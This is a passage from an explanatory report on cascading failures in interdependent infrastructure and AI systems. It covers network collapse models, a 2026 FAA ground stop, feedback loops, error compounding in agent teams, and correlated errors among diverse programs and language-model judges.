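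Hubs, meaning nodes with very many links, help a single network withstand random failures but make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to them. Havlin and colleagues use the first effect to explain why the internet copes well with random failures. In an interdependent pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node is cut off. If the average number of links stays fixed, more hubs also mean more nodes with few links, which are cut off first. A pair with a broad spread of links therefore breaks up sooner than a pair in which every node has about the same number. This result assumes random pairing, whereas an engineer who knows which nodes are hubs can choose what they depend on.

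As one network's average number of links per node grows relative to the other's, the threshold falls and the final jump shrinks, until the pair behaves almost like a single network.

### When only some nodes depend on the other network

Few real systems depend on each other completely. Some communications sites, for example, have emergency power and keep running when the local power station stops. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin studied this partial dependence in 2010, and Havlin and colleagues summarise the results. In the extended model, only a chosen share of A's nodes depend on B, and a chosen share of B's nodes depend on A.

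With 80% of the nodes in each network dependent, the system still collapses abruptly. With 10% dependent, it degrades smoothly like a single network. The review also follows cascades close to the point of collapse in pairs of networks with 800,000 nodes each and an average of only 2.5 links:

| Share of A that depends on B | Share of B that depends on A | Initial loss in A near the point of collapse | Collapse |
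|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | about 25% | abrupt |
| 20% | 75% | about 40% | gradual |

For networks averaging 2.5 links per node, the formulas show that a single network can lose up to 60% of its nodes before it collapses, while a fully interdependent pair can tolerate a loss of less than 2%. Sparse networks that depend on each other completely can therefore tolerate almost no loss, but making a minority of nodes independent helps a great deal.

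This is the model's most useful result for infrastructure designers, because it concerns the kind of collapse as well as its likelihood. A gradual decline leaves part of the service running and gives staff a chance to react. But the model treats independence as permanent, and a site with a battery is independent only until the battery runs out.

### What the model leaves out

Havlin and colleagues illustrate the cascade on a map of Italy, which had a nationwide blackout on 28 September 2003. They use the real positions of power stations and communication servers and connect each server to the nearest station. When one station fails, four servers lose power and three more lose contact with the main cluster. The stations that depend on these seven servers then shut down, and the damage eventually covers more than half of the system. Havlin and colleagues attribute the real blackout to this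 kind of coupling, but the map is weak evidence for that because it shows the model applied to Italian geography, not a record of which servers failed that day.

The basic version of the model leaves out geography, since its links and dependencies are random. A real storm damages neighbouring sites, which often depend on one another. The model also leaves out how long each stage of a cascade lasts, although a crew could replace a transformer during a stage that lasted a day. It includes no repairs, and no operator disconnects a district to save the rest.

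The rule that everything outside the main cluster stops working is also too strict. A town with its own power station can sometimes still have power after it is cut off from the national grid, and a hospital with a generator certainly can. These omissions mostly make the model overestimate how far a given failure will spread.

A more serious omission is that the model ignores overload, so it may underestimate how far a failure spreads. Nodes in the model fail only when they lose a connection or a partner. When a real power line fails, the current it carried moves to other lines, which may then overload and fail even though they are still connected.

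The effect of joining two networks is different when overload is the danger. Suppose that two grids each have four lines with a capacity of 100 megawatts, and that the load of a failed line spreads evenly over all the lines that remain. (Real current divides less neatly.) One line in the first grid fails:

| Load on each line before the failure | Grids separate | Grids joined |
|---|---|---|
| 70 MW | 93 MW on each remaining line, no further failures | 80 MW, no further failures |
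| 80 MW | 107 MW, the first grid fails | 91 MW, no further failures |
| 90 MW | 120 MW, the first grid fails | 103 MW, both grids fail |

At 80 megawatts the connection keeps the first grid from failing, but at 90 it brings down the second grid, which would otherwise have been untouched. Joining the grids therefore prevents a moderate failure on fairly busy days but causes a much larger one on the busiest days. By the three-point test, the joined system may look better at ordinary loads and still have a worse tail. The best amount of connection depends on how often the lines run close to their limit, so an operator who joins the grids and then uses the spare capacity to carry more power on every line can lose the benefit.

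Neither the connection model nor the overload example covers bad information, such as a wrong forecast that one AI system passes to another.

### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained large accidents without equations, using two properties of a system. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so there is no time to think once something has gone wrong. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see.

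Perrow was concerned with systems that are both tightly coupled and full of unexpected interactions, such as nuclear power stations. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can work out in advance how it might fail, while a university has many unexpected interactions but most of its problems aren't urgent. In a system with both properties, several small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the failure will develop faster than people can understand it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds further interactions.

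The theory is hard to test because there is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, and almost any system looks complex after an accident. It is also little help in predicting when an accident will happen. It is useful as a prompt to ask how quickly a fault would cross a planned connection and whether anyone would recognise the fault in time.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

On a Friday afternoon in November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departures nationwide for more than four hours. The cause was a fault in the network that carries radar data and radio traffic between air traffic control sites. L3Harris, a contractor, runs this network and was replacing its copper lines with fibre. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that 3,700 of these conversions were finished and 1,500 remained, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*.

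The main account of the installation is Bedford's testimony, reported in MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Most of the times and technical figures come from Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) and WOND Radio's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026).

- **21 October.** Technicians tried to install a new router, a device that directs data traffic, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. They failed. Another router, installed in Texas a few weeks before the ground stop, also misbehaved.
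- **13 November, afternoon.** The technicians returned to El Dorado. The router had trouble configuring itself because the fibre line had a fault, but a technician forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages by way of a backup copper line, at a rate of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.
- **About 3:30 p.m. Eastern time.** The flood overwhelmed old equipment elsewhere in the network. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. The signals came and went, on both the primary and the backup lines.
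- **3:54 p.m.** The FAA ordered the ground stop. Roughly 3,500 flights were in the air.
- **Evening.** L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network became stable again. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

Scribner's *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that the aircraft in the air landed safely. The schedule took much longer to recover because crews and aircraft were in the wrong places. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days. The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

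Nobody has shown that AI played a role, and the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. The case matters for AI because an AI system that depended on this network would have received the same intermittent data as the controllers.

The FAA and its contractor, L3Harris, describe the cause differently. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the move from copper to fibre "compounded". Bedford said a router had been badly installed on a flawed line, which ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes as the preliminary root cause. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that a day later the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed L3Harris for configuring the router wrongly and monitoring the network poorly. Duffy also admitted that the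 FAA's own oversight had been too weak.

These accounts can all be true. Most likely, forcing an installation through on a faulty line triggered a hidden incompatibility in the network. Bedford's testimony supports this, because he described both the bad installation and a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris noticed until three elements combined at the same moment. A hidden incompatibility would also explain why, as Burke reports, 68 similar devices elsewhere had caused no trouble. The malfunctioning router in Texas is a reason to doubt that one technician's mistake explains the whole failure.

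The remaining dispute is mostly about who was responsible, and everyone involved has an interest in the answer. L3Harris has a $1.7 billion contract to upgrade the network. Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, which makes old equipment a convenient explanation. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, told Burke that the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, and that the software change L3Harris has requested is for another manufacturer's router. On 2 December Duffy's department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, which disputes Duffy's claim that it failed to hand over test logs.

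The accident fits Perrow's theory in some ways. Individually minor faults combined unexpectedly, and the flood reached distant control centres before anyone had traced it. But calling the accident "normal" could make it sound less preventable than it was. The first installation's failure three weeks earlier was a warning, and better monitoring might have located the flood sooner.

The connection model fits much less well. Two sites out of thousands were at fault, and in the model, removing two random nodes from a large, well-connected network would do almost nothing. But the faulty sites here kept running and sent too much. The links, which keep the network together in the model, carried the excess across the country, and the backup copper line made matters worse for the same reason. Disconnecting the two sites ended the problem, even though it removed working connections.

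L3Harris and the FAA have since taken temporary measures. According to Hanson, the FAA switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones. Bedford said staff were also searching the network for other design flaws. Switching off the function prevents a repeat of this flood. The search could make the network better than it was before the accident if it finds flaws that have not yet caused harm.

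### The loop in the invented grid

In the invented grid operator's region, the grid, the telecom network and the cloud site depend on each other. Suppose demand on a winter afternoon is 8,000 megawatts, and a cluster of data centres near the cloud site uses 1,200 of them.

At five o'clock lightning strikes a power line. The line recovers almost at once, but the voltage dips across the district for a fraction of a second. The dip triggers the protective controls at every data centre, and all the sites switch to their own generators. This is a common-cause failure, even though no equipment is broken and each site has worked as designed. The N−1 calculation did not reveal this risk because it holds customers' demand constant.

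The grid is now generating 1,200 megawatts too much, equal to 15% of the earlier demand. Its frequency rises, and two power stations with a combined output of 1,500 megawatts shut down to protect their turbines, which leaves a shortage of 300 megawatts. To keep the rest of the region supplied, control room staff cut power to several districts, not knowing that one of them contains the main telephone exchanges.

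The exchanges have batteries for three hours. If the staff restore power by seven, the outage affects only the customers there and does not spread through the loop. Otherwise, the batteries all run out at about eight, because the exchanges lost power at the same time. The meters stop reporting, the screens in the control room freeze, and the telephones stop working. The cloud site still has fuel for its generators, but its instructions no longer reach the power stations, which continue to follow the last ones they received while demand changes. The shortage grows and more districts lose power, including some that supply other parts of the telecom network.

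In the partial-dependence model, most of the exchanges would count as independent of the grid at five o'clock, but nearly all would count as dependent on it by eight. The staff now need the telephones to coordinate the power stations, but restoring the telephones requires power from those stations.

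## How a wrong output spreads from one AI system to the next

Suppose that all the equipment in the invented grid operator's region works, but the weather service's AI predicts a temperature a few degrees too high for a cold evening on which demand will reach 8,000 megawatts. The error then spreads in five steps:

1. The grid operator's AI takes the temperature and forecasts demand of 7,600 megawatts. The figure is wrong but plausible, because many winter evenings have demand of about that size.
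2. No alarm sounds. The software checks only that the forecast is recent and lies between 4,000 and 10,000 megawatts.
3. The program that works out the dispatch instructions uses the 7,600 as if it were a measurement. The weather service may have published a wide margin of error, but only one number travels down the chain.
4. The power stations follow their instructions, and units that need several hours to start stay off.
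5. By six o'clock the running units can produce no more, and staff disconnect districts that would have used 400 megawatts. The meters record demand of 7,600 megawatts.

The records now show a perfect forecast. If the operator retrains the AI on them, the AI will learn that such an evening needs 7,600 megawatts and will probably repeat the error. An engineer can correct the records by adding an estimate of the unmet demand, but somebody first has to notice that the meters measured only the power customers received, which was less than they wanted.

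### Models that learn from their own effects

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model feedback loop, in which a model's training or validation data depend on decisions people based on its earlier predictions. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO from this patient and others like them, and they die. Once retrained, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the data cannot show this because nobody in the group receives it.

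A loop can also make a good model look bad. In another of their examples, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital that judges the model by its accuracy might drop it even though its warnings help patients. Retraining on these cases without recording the treatment could be worse, since the model would learn to classify such patients as safe.

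These examples are hypothetical, and there is less evidence for the size of the effect. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which acting on a model's predictions made the model less valid over time. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) derives two possible limits for the data under repeated retraining. The data either gather at a single value or spread out until their density is zero everywhere. An operator would presumably notice a problem long before the data reached either limit. Feedback loops can also run through several models. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* warns that the outputs of today's models enter public data and are then used to train later models, so errors could compound with each generation.

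*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a system can have better properties with a feedback loop than without one. Grid balancing depends on such a loop, in which the operator measures the frequency and corrects it, whatever the forecast was. The demand meters in the example, however, show demand that the operator's own decision had already changed.

An operator can test for a harmful loop. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding a little random noise to a model's predictions and checking whether its later predictions change in response. The method was piloted in a search engine. A grid operator could probably vary its forecast by a few megawatts without harm, but random changes are much harder to justify when a prediction decides who gets life-saving treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials in which some hospital units use the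 model and others don't, but these can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish. They also suggest models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, such as survival with ECMO and survival without it. Such models need good data on treated patients, and a hospital that has already excluded a group from treatment will not have that data for the group.

### Ten steps in a row

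If a task has ten steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If a check after every step finds and corrects 80% of the errors, each step goes wrong only 0.2% of the time, and the chance that all ten are right rises to 0.998¹⁰, or about 98%. The checks reduce failures from about one run in ten to one in fifty.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of a flawless run falls to *s* after about

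*H* = ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

The chance of getting every step right falls to 50% after 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate, and after about 346 steps at 99.8%. This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, errors are independent and the system never corrects itself.

Errors in infrastructure are unlikely to be independent, because an unfamiliar situation makes several steps harder at once. Suppose one day in 20 is hard, and each step goes wrong 10% of the time on that day and about 0.5% of the time on the others. The average error rate per step is still 1%. The chance that all ten steps are right is then:

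| | Ordinary days | Hard days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 95% | 35% | 92% |
| Checks catch 80% of errors every day | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| Checks catch 80% on ordinary days and none on hard days | 99% | 35% | 96% |

Without checks, the average success rate rises from 90% to 92%, because many of the errors now occur in the same runs. But nearly two-thirds of runs fail on a hard day, which is probably when the grid has the least slack. The 98% figure holds only if the checks work as well on hard days as on easy ones, and a check that uses a similar model may well fail on the same days.

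Errors can also be dependent because one causes the next. This changes how much goes wrong after the first error. If each step is right 99% of the time when its input is correct, the chance of a flawless run is still 90%, since every input in such a run is correct. Sinha and colleagues tested how errors affect later steps in language models, the systems behind most AI agents. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each and had it look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the models' earlier turns. The more they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

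Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before they answer did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier answers from the input helped the other models. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), a planted false fact similarly persisted when each prediction became the input to the next, but faded in a design that did not feed predictions back. How much one error damages later steps therefore depends partly on the system's design.

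Checking every step can let a system complete very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps without a mistake. It generated at least three answers for each step and chose between them by vote. To have even a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake, a system must average fewer than about 0.7 errors per million steps. The puzzle suits the method because every step has a definite right answer. Even so, a few steps needed notably more rounds of voting than the rest, which suggests that some steps were harder than others.

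### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers have also studied errors in teams of language-model agents that divide up work and message each other. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) deliberately made some agents faulty and compared three team structures. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent passes work to two others that consult each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. Letting agents challenge each other and adding an inspector helped the teams recover from up to 96.4% of the errors.

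*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, office work, planning in the game Minecraft, software repair and command-line work. The teams had the same computing budget as a single agent.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error factor | Turns per task |
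|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The error factor of 17.2 is an estimate, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the number of tasks that teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the number for a single agent. The success rates in the table imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and roughly 1.0 for the other teams. When the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the error factor alone had no significant effect on performance.

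The independent agents were also at an unusual disadvantage because a final step joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so any agent's mistake went straight into the result. The result is therefore weak evidence about independent systems whose answers are compared, as they were in the million-step system.

The effect of a coordinator depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study company filings and news separately, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft planning, where each action depends on the one before, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A grid operator has both kinds of work, since it can make forecasts for each district separately but has to follow a strict order when restarting a grid after a blackout.

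Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed one false statement through six software frameworks for agent teams. They put an outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's standing instructions and counted the agents that relied on it. In five of the six frameworks it reached every agent, even in some teams that had a reviewer. It spread along chains one agent at a time, but in teams with a coordinator it spread to all the workers once the coordinator had adopted it. A coordinator can stop most of its workers' errors but spread its own to the whole team. A false statement that began with the coordinator reached 100% of agents, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in another.

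The researchers model this like an epidemic. In each round, an agent that relies on the false statement passes it to each reader with probability β, and agents drop it at a rate δ. The error grows at first if

βρ(*A*) > δ,

where *A* is the table of which agent reads which, and ρ(*A*), its largest eigenvalue in absolute size, measures how strongly outputs feed back into the team. If four agents all read each other, ρ is 3. With the values that Xie and colleagues estimated for teams of equals, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the left side would be 1.11, about 44 times the right. In a strictly one-way chain ρ is zero, yet an error can still travel to the end. The condition is thus a test for errors that multiply, and a system can pass it and still deliver a wrong answer.

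False claims inserted into an ordinary message spread much less and rarely reached the final output, although in one setting they did in 46.7% of runs. The agents probably gave more weight to the standing instructions. A weather feed or a central settings file has a similar status in infrastructure, because the programs that use it rarely have another source to check it against.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are less effective. When they moved the correction from the second message step to the sixth, the number of contaminated rounds rose from 1.0 to 3.9. But this measure counts the rounds before the correction, so it was almost certain to rise. The result doesn't show that an older error is harder to remove, though that is plausible.

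Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared the effect of giving an error to one agent with that of giving the same error to all of them. The agents answered questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, in six arrangements that included a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. On average, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 when all did. The shared error did more damage in every arrangement, including the vote. The shared error is the closest experimental match to the wrong temperature in the invented region, if the forecasts for all its districts use the same weather feed.

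Passing work along a chain can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), up to three different models answered in turn, each given the original question and all earlier answers. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third. From one model to the next, 54.6% of claims were corrected or weakened and only 7.3% became worse. But factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because later models deleted true claims or wrongly "corrected" them.

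The improvement is weaker evidence for chaining models than it looks. Each model's average score equals the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 evidently always came first and LLaMA-3-70B third. The improvement may therefore come from LLaMA's style of answering rather than from the chain. Running the models in a different order would show which explanation is right.

### From office tasks to infrastructure

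None of these experiments involved physical equipment, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lack real-world feedback loops. The error rates were also much higher than those of infrastructure. Their single agents failed 53% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have had a ratio of only 1.9. The failure rate of a system that normally fails once in 1,000 runs could rise by a much larger factor, so the small ratios from office tasks don't show that the increase would be small in such a system.

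In physical systems, measurements can expose a wrong prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how small prediction errors compound when a model feeds them back into itself, and lists methods that periodically return to observed evidence. A power grid's frequency provides such evidence within seconds, so experiments with text alone may overstate how long an error would survive on a grid. But the frequency falls only once there is a shortage, and by then it is too late to start a generating unit that needs several hours. The hospital in the ECMO example has no equivalent signal, because nobody can observe whether an untreated patient would have lived with treatment.

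Time also limits what a coordinator can do. In the experiments, a team with a coordinator needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent. That many turns could be acceptable for planning the next day's schedule, but hardly for balancing the grid from minute to minute.

The findings about shared inputs and central positions probably carry over best, because they depend mainly on which system reads which output. An operator can test them on its own systems. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to planted errors, then combined these measurements along the team's connections to predict the effect on the final answer. Their predictions ranked the test conditions well on the main task, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85, but the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. A grid operator could run a similar test in a simulator by setting the temperature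 two degrees too high and recording how much each program's output changes. The results would roughly rank which inputs most need a second source, but would not reliably estimate how many megawatts an error would affect.

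## Redundancy and copies that fail together

A second temperature feed protects the hypothetical grid operator only if it is right on the evenings when the first is wrong. Two weather services that use the same satellite data may well miss the same cold front, so what the copies share matters at least as much as how many there are.

### Standby copies, votes and diverse designs

A standby copy takes over when the main one fails, as a hospital's generator does in a power cut. Suppose a component fails 1% of the time when needed. If two such components fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). But something has to detect the failure and switch to the spare. If it detects only 95% of failures, the pair fails about 0.06% of the time, six times as often. The wrong forecast of 7,600 megawatts was harder to detect than a stopped computer, so a standby AI would have stayed idle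 that evening.

Engineers can catch wrong outputs by running copies in parallel and comparing their results. With only two copies, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so the system needs a safe response when they differ. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give two examples from the 1980s. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control disconnected when its two programs differed by more than a set amount, and the crew could land without it. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways' signals turned red when the two programs controlling them disagreed.

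Stopping whenever two programs disagree causes more interruptions. If each program is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other, they disagree about 2% of the time, so the system stops about twice as often as a single program would make a mistake. A railway can tolerate that at a signal, but a grid operator could hardly stop sending dispatch instructions on one day in fifty.

Three copies can vote, and the majority is wrong if at least two copies are wrong in the same way. If the copies fail independently and each is wrong 1% of the time, this happens in at most 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, of cases. That error rate is higher than an ideal standby pair's, but voting works without anyone knowing which copy has failed. If each copy is wrong more than half the time, as an AI may be in an unfamiliar situation, and the copies err independently but give the same wrong answer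 when they do, the majority will be wrong more often than a single copy.

Running identical copies of a program protects against broken hardware, but copies given the same inputs usually make the same mistakes. Engineers therefore also use diverse designs, in which each version does the job differently. For example, the grid operator could compare its AI's forecast with one that ignores temperature and starts from the previous evening's demand.

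### What a common cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose each copy fails with probability *p*, and a share *c* of those failures has a common cause that disables every copy at once. The chance that all *n* copies fail is then roughly

*cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)ⁿ.

For a component that fails 1% of the time, this gives:

| Copies | No common cause | 1% of failures have one | 10% of failures have one |
|---|---|---|---|
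| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

If each copy fails 1% of the time and 10% of those failures have a common cause that disables every copy, a second copy reduces the failure rate about ninefold, instead of the hundredfold expected if failures were independent. A third copy barely helps, because no number of copies can bring the rate below 0.1%. An operator with two copies would gain far more by reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 10% to 1% than by adding a third copy.

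Statisticians often describe the same problem with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two components fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to work out how often two AI checkers accept the same false claim. If the checkers are wrong about false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, both are wrong with probability

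*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two copies each fail 1% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, they fail together 0.11% of the time. That correlation would look weak in most fields, but here it makes joint failures eleven times as common as they would be if the copies failed independently.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the classic 1986 test of diverse software, Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program independently, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other.

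Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

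About half the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities still made some of the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision their programs used. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. Another possible explanation is that testing removes unusual slips more easily than common misunderstandings.

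The experiment was limited to one problem, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers cannot calculate the reliability of diverse programs by assuming they fail independently, not that such programs are useless. Some supporters of the method objected, and the two answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately.

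Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 such inputs were expected. Using different languages hardly helped. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to use the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

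Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. A single program failed 387 times per million inputs on average, and a group failed 131 times. This threefold reduction is a real gain, and they consider it strong evidence for the method. But independent programs with the same error rates would have failed as a group only about 0.3 times per million, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. Over half of all the individual failures also came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group could easily outvote. Testing would have caught that program too, since 27 of the 48 programs never failed at all.

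### Language models with the same blind spots

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which is a reason to expect them to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

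Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two. A customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

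Matching wrong answers don't show how often two models are wrong on the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers both. It builds on a simple adjustment for chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence. They applied the measure to 130 models, comparing only models of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

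Shared mistakes are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher marks to models with mistakes like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

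Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. For independent judges this would have been 99.99%. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the "errors" are debatable. The unanimous panel would still deserve much less trust than its size suggests.

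A vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually picked the same wrong option. The coding agents' vote looked better partly because Ron and colleagues compared it with the average program instead of the best. Comparing with the average is less demanding but also reasonable, because an operator rarely knows in advance which model will do best in unusual conditions.

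Asking one model the same question many times helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates, which resemble forecasts more than multiple-choice questions do. The scatter between one model's repeated answers was independent, so averaging removes it. But 15 different models tended to be too high or too low on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 between their errors, and averaging their answers does not remove this shared error.

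### Whether different families help

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only slightly, if at all. With one way of reading the models' internal signals, that share fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another way of reading the signals, the share rose slightly. They conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

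That conclusion probably depends on how often the models were wrong. By their formula, if two checkers each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint errors by about a sixth. If they each err 1% of the time, it cuts joint errors by more than a quarter, because nearly all joint errors then come from the correlation. Diversity therefore helps more in reliable systems, which infrastructure needs. But even a cut of a quarter is small next to the hundredfold improvement that two independent checkers would give over a single one.

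Correlations between pairs also leave out something important about larger groups. Take four questions and three models that are each wrong on two of them:

| | Model A wrong on | Model B wrong on | Model C wrong on | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | question 1 | question 1 |
| Group 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | never | questions 1, 2 and 3 |

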